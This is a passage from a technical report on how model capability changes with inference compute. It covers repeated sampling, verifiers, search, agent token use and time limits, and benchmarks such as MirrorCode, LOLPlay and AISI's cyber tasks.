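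Better scores narrow the gap but don't close it. Hariri and colleagues also had Qwen3.6, a newer model, grade responses to 186 competition problems for understanding, valid reasoning and a well-supported conclusion, without seeing the official answers. It graded four sets of 80 responses per problem, one from Qwen3.6 itself and three from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at different effort settings. On 8% to 16% of the problems, the responses included a right answer but the grader did not choose it.

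### Exact and inexact checkers

With an exact checker, the operator can tell which samples are correct. A proof checker, for example, accepts only valid proofs, so the operator's success rate equals pass@k. Unit tests are less exact. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could pass on one run and fail on another with the same code.

Iyengar derives what an inexact checker does to the success rate. Let t be the chance that it accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. It then accepts any given attempt with probability s = t × p + f × (1 − p). If the operator submits one of the accepted attempts at random,

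success = (t × p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and success cannot exceed it, however many attempts are made. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, success on the task with p = 0.02 is 17.5% at 10 attempts, close to the 18.3% that a perfect checker would give. At 100 attempts it is 64%, compared with 87% for a perfect checker, and it never exceeds 67%. On the task with p = 0.4, the same checker has a ceiling of 98.5%. A flawed checker therefore lowers success most for an operator who makes many attempts at hard tasks, which narrows the gap between large and small operators.

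Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that on two coding benchmarks, weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the tests. Resampling therefore could not make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

The loss from making only one attempt depends heavily on the checker. Qwen3-30B scores 75.6% with one response, 78.3% with a vote over 80, and 91.7% if an exact checker picks from the 80. A single attempt therefore retains 0.96 of the voting score but 0.82 of the score with the exact checker. Operators without a checker lose less when compute is short because extra attempts would have raised their scores less.

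### Dividing compute by difficulty

Giving every task the same number of attempts wastes compute on tasks that need only one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much compute an operator could save by avoiding this waste. They had PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, answer each competition mathematics question 2,048 times, sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model was right, and chose the best method for each level.

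Matching the method to the question's difficulty saved up to three-quarters of the compute. When the model searched with the help of a scorer, 16 answers generated this way did nearly as well as 64 generated without regard to difficulty. When it revised its own earlier answers, 64 did better than 256. Easy questions gained most from a series of revisions, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. No method made much progress on the hardest questions, where a model about 14 times larger was a better use of compute. The savings don't count the compute spent generating the 2,048 answers used to measure difficulty, so an operator would save less in practice.

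Iyengar's results support the basic idea with an estimate of difficulty that takes much less compute. His planner uses a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task, to estimate success rates and checker errors, then splits the budget on new tasks between models, attempts and checks. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. An operator with a reliable checker can get part of this benefit without planning by stopping at the first success, much as the escalation rule for reasoning effort does.

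The revision results are more dated. Snell and colleagues had to train their model specially to revise its answers, and it still turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. Reasoning models now learn to revise within a single attempt as part of their ordinary training.

### Searching through partial solutions

Snell and colleagues also tried methods that score unfinished solutions, to avoid using compute to finish bad ones. These rely on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In beam search, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, the model continues each in four ways, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

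Beam search clearly beat sampling whole answers when budgets were small, but its advantage shrank and often disappeared as budgets grew. On easy questions, accuracy fell as the search intensified. The search was selecting solutions that the scorer rated too highly. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for the same compute.

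Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort differently. It repeatedly chooses a branch, extends it, estimates how well it turns out and updates the averages along the way. A common rule is to choose the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln n / m)

where Q is the branch's average result so far, m the number of times the search has tried it, n the number of times it has reached the fork, and c a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has reached a fork 60 times. A branch that averages 0.6 over 50 tries gets 0.89, and one that averages 0.5 over 10 tries gets 1.14, so the search goes to the less-explored branch.

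Search methods that prune partial solutions can discard the right path early. As Hariri and colleagues point out, if a search prunes every partial solution that leads to a right answer, more compute later can't recover that answer. Pruning is safe only when a check proves that a partial solution can't succeed, and learned scorers generally don't provide such proof.

Models trained to reason at length now do part of the work of sampling and search. A model like DeepSeek-R1 can follow one idea, see it fail and try another in the same text, with the failed idea still in context. It needs no separate scorer, which would take up memory and could be exploited. An operator who can't run a search system therefore probably loses less than in 2024. But the model follows only one path at a time and has to notice its own early mistakes. Long reasoning is also slower than voting among parallel samples.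 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that it used fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, but that voting was up to 1.6 times faster. Agents face the same trade-off between tokens and speed.

### Getting by with fewer samples

Another way to save compute is to abandon unpromising attempts. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, a method that judges an attempt by the model's confidence in its own tokens. Confidence is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and low when it spreads it over several. DeepConf averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the attempt's score.

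For each problem, DeepConf first completes 16 attempts and uses their confidence scores to set a threshold. It then stops any new attempt whose confidence falls below that threshold. It takes a vote among the finished attempts, weighted by confidence, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight or the budget runs out.

On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.1% with a plain vote over 512 attempts. The stricter version of DeepConf scored 97.9% with 85% fewer tokens. Across the competition tests, this version saved 43% to 85% of the tokens, and accuracy fell slightly in a few cases. It still used an average of about 1.6 million tokens per AIME problem, nearly 80 times as many as a single attempt, which scored 91.8%.

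Two later studies cast doubt on how much a model's confidence helps when there are few attempts. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16 times on each of 500 mathematics problems. A longer attempt has more chances for its confidence to dip, so the DeepConf score mostly measured length. Once Mallappa corrected for length, the score predicted right answers no better than chance, and stopping attempts based on confidence did no better than running fewer attempts. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence against plain voting over eight answers, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a reliable improvement.

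Neither study rules out a benefit with larger models and hundreds of attempts, where Fu and colleagues found one. But an operator short of compute is more likely to run eight or 16 attempts.

Stopping when the answers agree is simpler. Suppose an operator samples three answers and continues to 16 only if they differ. If the first three agree on 90% of questions, the model generates an average of 4.3 answers per question instead of 16. When the model makes the same mistake every time, stopping early loses no accuracy, because the full vote would also have been wrong.

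Voting may also help partly by making up for attempts that run out of tokens. Mallappa's model scored 78.6% on its MATH-500 problems with one attempt and 92.0% with a vote over 16. But 17.7% of the attempts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, and those that had not finished reasoning counted as wrong. Forcing an answer at the limit might have produced some of the same gain without extra attempts.

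### Misreading pass@k

Pass@k overstates the accuracy an operator can deliver on a task that has no verifier. For Qwen3-30B, pass@k is 91.7% but voting achieves only 78.3%, a difference of 13 points. The overstatement is worse on multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, gpt-oss-20b at high effort has an average accuracy of 45% and a pass@80 of 82%, and some of that difference must come from lucky guesses.

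*Beyond Pass@k* describes another misuse, in which evaluators enter the number of test cases into the formula as the number of attempts, even though ten tests of one program are evidence about only one attempt.

It is just as common a mistake to assume that all attempts are independent. Separate samples from one model on one task usually are, if p is the success rate for that task rather than a benchmark average. Attempts that share tools, feedback or a search tree may not be. Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help, because it may fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems.

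Shared errors also weaken panels of AI judges and averages of repeated estimates. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39 for nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.91 between repeated numerical estimates by the same small model, so 30 estimates were worth only 1.1.

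A pass@k curve also varies from one set of samples to the next. Hariri and colleagues distinguish replaying a run exactly from getting a statistically similar result in a new one. Fixing the random seed helps with exact replay but does not show how much the result would vary with new samples. Replay can fail even with a fixed seed, because a different batch size or numerical precision can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and therefore the rest of its reasoning.

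## How many tokens and how much time long agentic tasks take

Repeated sampling uses twice as many tokens for twice as many samples, so an operator can easily calculate its token use in advance. An agent's token use is harder to predict because each step makes every later step longer.

### Inside an agent's loop

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) breaks an agent's run into repeated steps. The model receives a context, which at first contains only its instructions and the task. It writes a response, which may include reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as running a test. The harness runs the tool, adds the response and the result to the end of the context, and calls the model again. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

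Suppose the instructions and task take up 5,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and the tool returns 1,500. The first call reads 5,000 tokens, the second 7,000 and the thirtieth 63,000. With K calls, a starting context of P tokens and a tokens added per call,

total input = K × P + a × K × (K − 1) / 2

For 30 calls, that is 150,000 + 870,000, or 1.02 million input tokens. The model outputs only 15,000. Of the input tokens, 63,000 are new and the other 957,000 (94%) are repeated from earlier calls. Doubling the run to 60 calls doubles the output but raises the input to 3.84 million tokens, nearly four times as much. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports this quadratic growth in coding agents such as Codex.

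Context compaction limits how long the record can grow. Suppose the harness summarises the record whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens and continues from a summary of 10,000. The average call then reads about 70,000 tokens, so total tokens rise in proportion to the number of calls, by about 70 million for every further 1,000. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) notes that a compaction threshold limits the largest single prompt but not the total over a run. Compaction also takes some computation. The model has to read the old record to summarise it, and when the harness changes an early part of the record, the cache for everything after the change can't be reused.

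### What real agents read and write

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar figures for a company that first used Claude Opus through the cloud and then ran GLM, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

| Agent | Input tokens | Share of input from cache | Output tokens | Input per output token |
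|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one engineer | 989 million | 95.1% | 3.6 million | 273 |
| Claude Opus, company | 15.3 billion | 99.3% | 20.2 million | 758 |
| GLM, same company | 900 million | 86.4% | 5.1 million | 178 |

A research agent also used mostly cached input. In one run for *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reread 185.4 million tokens from the cache, while its new input and output totaled 1.2 million. The ratio of input to output varies widely, though, from 57 in the pilot mentioned at the start of the report to 758 in this run, so two agents that each use 10 million tokens may write very different amounts.

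In the Claude Code record, the average call read 70,000 cached tokens in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. The figure grew only 1.4-fold within a single task, so most of what the agent reread late in a session was left over from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with a fresh context would have cut energy use by about 60%. An operator with little hardware could easily make this saving if the agent doesn't need what it learned in earlier tasks.

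Even cached text takes some energy to use. For a typical call with about 153,000 cached tokens, the researchers estimate that the cached text took 3.7 watt-hours, compared with 13 watt-hours if the chips had processed it from scratch. The estimate is rough because they checked their energy model only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens.

They also found that the main log recorded only the last call of each subagent, a separate copy of the assistant that handles part of a task, so it understated the tokens used in delegated work by a factor of ten. An evaluator who takes an agent's token use from such a log could seriously underestimate the budget another operator would need.

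### Tokens compared with human working time

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of how many tokens agents use on a task with how long a skilled person would take. For each task, it found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models, and 78 of AISI's own narrow cyber tasks, attempted by 11. In both sets, this minimum grew with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's rule of thumb is that a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

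The exponent and the rule of thumb do not agree if tokens are the dependent variable, as in

tokens = c × (human time)^β

If β is 1, a task that takes a person 60 times as long takes 60 times as many tokens. The rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many tokens when going from a minute to an hour, and again from an hour to a 40-hour week. That would require a β of about 1.7 for the first step and 1.9 for the second. The table compares the possible readings, assuming a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens.

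| Relation | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time^0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens grow as time^1.0 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Time grows as tokens^0.7 | 5,000 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's rule of thumb | thousands | millions | billions |

The third row comes closest, so the exponent may describe human time as a function of tokens. But AISI doesn't say so, and in its main text it describes the compute needed as rising in proportion to human time, which would fit the second row. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a related paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, studies how success on individual tasks depends on tokens rather than how tokens depend on human time. AISI lists its detailed analysis as forthcoming, and until it publishes the fit, an analyst shouldn't use the exponent to extrapolate from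 short tasks to long ones.

The arithmetic of the agent loop gives one reason tokens might grow faster than human time on short tasks. If the number of calls an agent makes is proportional to the time a person would take, its total tokens grow nearly with the square of that time until compaction begins, and roughly in proportion to it afterward.

One long task suggests a lower figure than the rule of thumb. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens, and a billion would cover about 17 weeks. This is only one exercise, but "billions" looks high as an estimate of the fewest tokens that could complete a week's work.

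### Why the cheapest success is a poor budget

AISI's comparison includes only tasks that at least one agent solved. It leaves out long tasks that need more tokens than the evaluators allowed but includes long tasks that happen to be easy for agents, so long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because agents solve easy tasks many times. The lowest token count among those runs is likely to be unusually low, whereas a hard task may have only one successful run.

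Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. The human times themselves may be part of the problem. METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in ordinary work, because the people it hires don't know the project beforehand.

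Token use varies widely even between tasks that are expected to take a person about the same time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models try to fix 500 real software faults four times each. Experts had estimated how long a developer would need to fix each one. The rank correlation between these estimates and the tokens used was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among faults that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average fault expected to take over an hour.

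Token use also varied between repeated runs on the same fault. The longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy was highest at intermediate token use, and runs that used many tokens more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Asking the model for an estimate beforehand helps little, because all the models underestimated their own token use.

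Jorgensen and colleagues found less variation than Bai and colleagues did when they looked at the tokens agents needed to succeed at a given task. The two findings are compatible because Bai and colleagues also counted failed runs, in which an agent can continue long after it stops making progress. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on faults that no model solved than on faults that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million.

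An operator has to pay for these failures too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the operator starts again after every failure, the average use per solved task is

tokens per solved task = successful run + ((1 − p) / p) × failed run

If half of all attempts succeed, and a success takes 10 million tokens while a failure takes 30 million, each solved task takes an average of 40 million tokens, four times as many as a successful run alone.

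*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that much of this token use comes from the amount of work in the task. People also spend more hours on larger projects. On this view, an operator who halves the budget for a long project may be cutting half the work rather than excess thinking. The repeated edits that Bai and colleagues found show that some of the tokens are wasted, but an operator can't count on such savings in every task.

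### Rebuilding whole programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, measures the long end of this range. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version, but it has no internet access. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one-third of tests that the agent never sees. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software.

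Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests, so Epoch AI calls it near-perfect rather than a strict pass. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times faster than an engineer working 40 hours a week. One run on a larger program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. Many other software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, which could stop an agent long before it finishes projects like these.

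The original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for most programs and more for the largest, with no time limit. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. These budgets are upper limits, so they don't show how much a successful attempt typically uses.

The programs are open source, so models may have seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain all of the successes, but some of them may have taken fewer tokens and less time than equally large new projects would.

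### Turning tokens into hours

To estimate how long a run takes, an analyst has to separate what the model writes from what it reads:

time ≈ written tokens / writing speed + new input / reading speed + time spent on tools

A model writes output tokens one after another, and the harness can't act on a response until it is finished. The next table covers only writing time and assumes that 1% of all tokens are output, between the 0.4% in the Claude Code record and the 1.7% in the earlier pilot. The speeds are illustrative: 100 tokens per second for a fast service, 10 for slow or crowded hardware, and 1 for an operator who has to load some of the weights from slower memory.

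| Total tokens | Written tokens | At 100 per second | At 10 per second | At 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100 million | 1 million | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |

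Processing input adds little time as long as the cache works. If a run uses 10 million tokens and 5% of them are new input, the chips process that new input in about 40 seconds. This assumes 12,800 tokens per second, the rate implied by the reprocessing test that Quilici and colleagues reported. Without a cache, the chips would process all 9.9 million input tokens, which would take 13 minutes.

Tools can take longer than reading. SemiAnalysis's *Agentic inference* describes a session as alternating between model requests, tool runs and waiting. If the same run makes 150 tool calls that take four seconds each, the tools add 10 minutes. At a writing speed of 100 tokens per second, the whole run then takes about 27 minutes: 17 for writing, less than one for reading and 10 for tools.

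If the operator gets ten times as many accelerators, reading becomes ten times as fast, but writing speeds up much less because it is serial. If writing speed doubles, the run takes about 18 minutes, only a third less than before, although the added hardware lets the operator run many more tasks at once.

Extra hardware shortens a single project more when agents can divide the work. They can do this well with separate parts of a program, but less well with a bug where each fix reveals the next problem. Delegated work also doesn't always run in parallel. In the Claude Code record, the main assistant had to wait for the subagent to finish in 106 of the 123 subtasks it delegated.

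### Work that can wait and work that cannot

A slow agent can still be useful on a task that stays the same while it works. At a tenth of the speed, the model would need at most 140 hours for a project like gotree, or about six days of continuous work, which is still less than the shortest human estimate of two weeks. Proving a theorem or analysing a fixed dataset can also wait, unless there is a deadline.

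In other tasks, the situation changes while the model is thinking. A customer may leave, a machine may need an immediate correction, or an opponent may act first. An operator with slow hardware may fail at such tasks even when the model would have found the right action.

*LOLPlay* (Yu, November 2026) tests agents in League of Legends, a fast team-based video game. An agent sees a screenshot, chooses mouse and keyboard actions, and then gets another screenshot, while the game keeps running. The 36 tasks include reaching a certain level, buying an item and destroying a tower. Each task has a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes and allows at most 100 responses. Two experienced players showed that people could complete all 36. Three models each attempted every task once at each of three effort settings.

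| Model | Effort | Tasks completed | Average time per request | Average responses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 25.0% | 7.5 s | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 25.0% | 8.4 s | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 13.9% | 8.9 s | 42.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 11.1% | 11.4 s | 33.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 11.1% | 10.3 s | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Low | 5.6% | 2.8 s | 89.8 |
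| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Medium | 2.8% | 3.1 s | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | High | 0.0% | 4.7 s | 77.0 |

No model did better at high effort than at low effort. Astra took more than twice as long per request at high effort, so it had fewer chances to react. In one medium-effort run, it received a screenshot of its character fighting monsters and took 145 seconds to respond. By the next screenshot, the character had killed a monster, died and returned to base, and an inactivity warning covered the place where Astra had just clicked.

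The differences are small, though. Astra completed nine tasks at low effort and six at high, but with one attempt per task, that gap could easily be due to chance. The request times also include network delays and retries, and GPT-6.1 Sol was slower at medium effort than at high. Yu therefore does not claim that the delay caused the failures.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash responded most quickly but completed the fewest tasks, and in one recorded game it kept clicking in the wrong places. On slow hardware, a model could make even fewer requests in the same time. If each of Astra's low-effort requests took five times as long, about nine would fit into the time that 44 take now.

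### When a timeout looks like inability

In LOLPlay, 129 of the 324 runs ended because time ran out, including 23 of Astra's 36 runs at high effort. Speed is part of the skill this benchmark tests, so these timeouts are real failures. Many software benchmarks also have a time limit, even though the tasks themselves have no deadline. Terminal-Bench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes.

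Suppose an agent needs to write 20,000 tokens and spend three minutes using tools to solve a task. At 100 tokens per second, it finishes in just over six minutes. At 20 tokens per second, it needs nearly 20 minutes, so a 15-minute limit stops it before it can submit. The slower run counts as a failure, although the model and its reasoning are the same. Retained capability on this task would then be calculated as zero, even though an operator willing to wait five more minutes would have the solution.

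An agent can run out of time long before it reaches a generous token limit. If 1% of tokens are output, an agent would have to write 165 tokens per second nonstop to use MirrorCode's 10 billion tokens in seven days. At 20 tokens per second, it could use at most 12% of them. The leaderboard's time limit would also have stopped the earlier 19-day run. The leaderboard's scores may understate what an operator with slow hardware and several months could achieve.

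McFadyen and colleagues warn that a success curve may stop rising because of timeouts rather than because the model has reached its limit. From their own runs, they calculated that Terminal-Bench's time limits allow roughly 1 to 7.3 million tokens, but an evaluator with slower hardware would get lower figures. Of the 61 sources on evaluation methods they reviewed, 77% did not state whether there was a time limit, so readers often can't check for this problem.

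Hitting a limit doesn't show that a model would have succeeded with more time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached LOLPlay's limit of 100 responses in 55 of its 72 runs at low and medium effort, and in 32 of those it had met no requirements. More time would probably have changed little. To check whether a limit affected the results, an evaluator can record why each run stopped and repeat the unfinished ones with a higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues did this for individual model calls, rerunning every attempt in which a call exceeded 90 minutes.

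## How agents do when their token budget is capped

A token cap gives the same result on fast and slow hardware, unlike a time limit, so it more cleanly measures what an agent loses when compute is short. McFadyen and colleagues have made the broadest set of such measurements. They gave agents unusually large budgets and recorded how many tokens each agent had used when it first succeeded, which let them calculate what the agents would have scored at any smaller budget.

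### Seven benchmarks with generous caps

The main experiment used six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each attempted five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro contain software tasks, and FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions in many subjects. HealthBench contains medical conversations, which a separate model grades against criteria written by doctors. The researchers also reused AISI's data on ten models that attempted 71 narrow cyber tasks and five that attempted The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise, which brought the total to 12 models.

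The caps, which include input tokens, ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The narrow cyber tasks had a cap of 50 million. All the agents used context compaction.

Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In the first, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score), and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the second, it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In both conditions, the model could submit up to 999 times, but the run stopped if another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The cyber data came only from runs with feedback.

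A run counted as a success if any submission was right, even when the model could not have known which one. This overstates the success rate an operator without a verifier would get. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

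The table compares average scores across models and conditions at the cap and at the budget published evaluations typically allow. Where the typical budget is a range, the table uses the top of it. The last column divides each gain by log₁₀(cap / typical budget), because the ratio between the two budgets varies across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
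|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets add little on the two software benchmarks. This is clearly true of SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. The Terminal-Bench curve was almost as steep as the one for FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain, because it amounts to between one and two problems out of 12 and varied greatly between models.

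On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. An operator could cut a 10-million-token budget by a factor of 600 and lose about a third of a point. The researchers suggest that the questions may depend on what a model already knows, that the grading model may be unable to tell good answers from better ones, or that the harness may not suit the task.

### The same curves read as losses

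At the caps, the average success rate of a single run was 62.5% on FrontierMath, 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, 65.7% on Terminal-Bench and 67.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Subtracting the gains from these scores gives the scores at the typical budgets. Retained capability is the score at the typical budget divided by the score at the cap. It is 0.81 on FrontierMath with a tenth of the tokens, 0.72 on Humanity's Last Exam with about an eightieth, and above 0.99 on SWE-Bench Pro with about half.

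These figures don't show the effect of a severe cut on the software benchmarks, because the typical budgets there are already large. AISI's July summary starts from a smaller budget. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software tasks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. AISI does not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The FrontierMath score rose from 50.8% to 62.5%, a relative gain of 23%, which suggests that they are relative. If so, cutting the budget from 10 million to 1 million tokens leaves a retained capability of 0.80 on the software tasks, compared with only about 0.6 if they are percentage points.

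These estimates may somewhat overstate the losses. The agents worked under the large caps, and the researchers applied the smaller ones only afterward, when analyzing the runs. An agent with a real cap of 1 million tokens might skip some checks or submit earlier. But Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments with token budgets suggest that just telling a model about its budget changes little, so an operator might have to train the model to get much of this benefit.

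Analysts can rarely repeat the calculation for other published scores. Of the 61 sources on evaluation methods that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 did not give a token budget.

### Submitting again, with and without feedback

Agents used some of the extra tokens to make further submissions. From the first submission to the last, success rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

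Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback but only 8.3 without, so an operator with a verifier loses more from a small budget on a test like this. On Terminal-Bench, feedback may partly make up for a smaller budget, because models with feedback achieved 90% of their gain from resubmitting by the fifth submission, while those without it needed up to 14 submissions.

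Many failed runs ended long before the tokens ran out. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs stopped because the model had submitted three equivalent answers, so a smaller budget would have changed few of those results. Some of these runs might have produced a new answer if they had continued. On Terminal-Bench, however, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens.

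### One long attempt or ten short ones

The same budget can be split across several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each. The middle columns of the table show results at each benchmark's cap, and the last column shows the total budget at which ten attempts start to do better. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the median.

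| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts, same total | Ten attempts better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The ten-attempt scores are pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so an operator can achieve them only with a way to recognise the successful attempt. With good tests and 10 million tokens for a Terminal-Bench task, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each do better than a single attempt. With only 2 million tokens, a single attempt does better, because ten attempts would get 200,000 tokens each, too few for most agents to make progress.

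Splitting the budget across several attempts also helps newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short attempts than with one long attempt at the full 10 million tokens. Someone running a recent model on few accelerators is therefore usually better off putting a small agent budget into one attempt.

### Cyber tasks between 10 and 50 million tokens

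Before the broader study, AISI had found steep inference-scaling curves on cyber tasks. It reported them in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, which it produced with Irregular, an AI security company. Each ran part of its own private test suite on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

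Newer models benefited more than older ones from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points to a model's score, each halving removes that many, so the share of capability retained depends on the starting score. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Assuming equal gains per doubling between those budgets, a cut from 50 million to 5 million tokens lowers the score by about 18 points, from 30% to 12%, which is a retained capability of 0.40. A model that starts at 80% and loses the same 18 points has a retained capability of 0.78.

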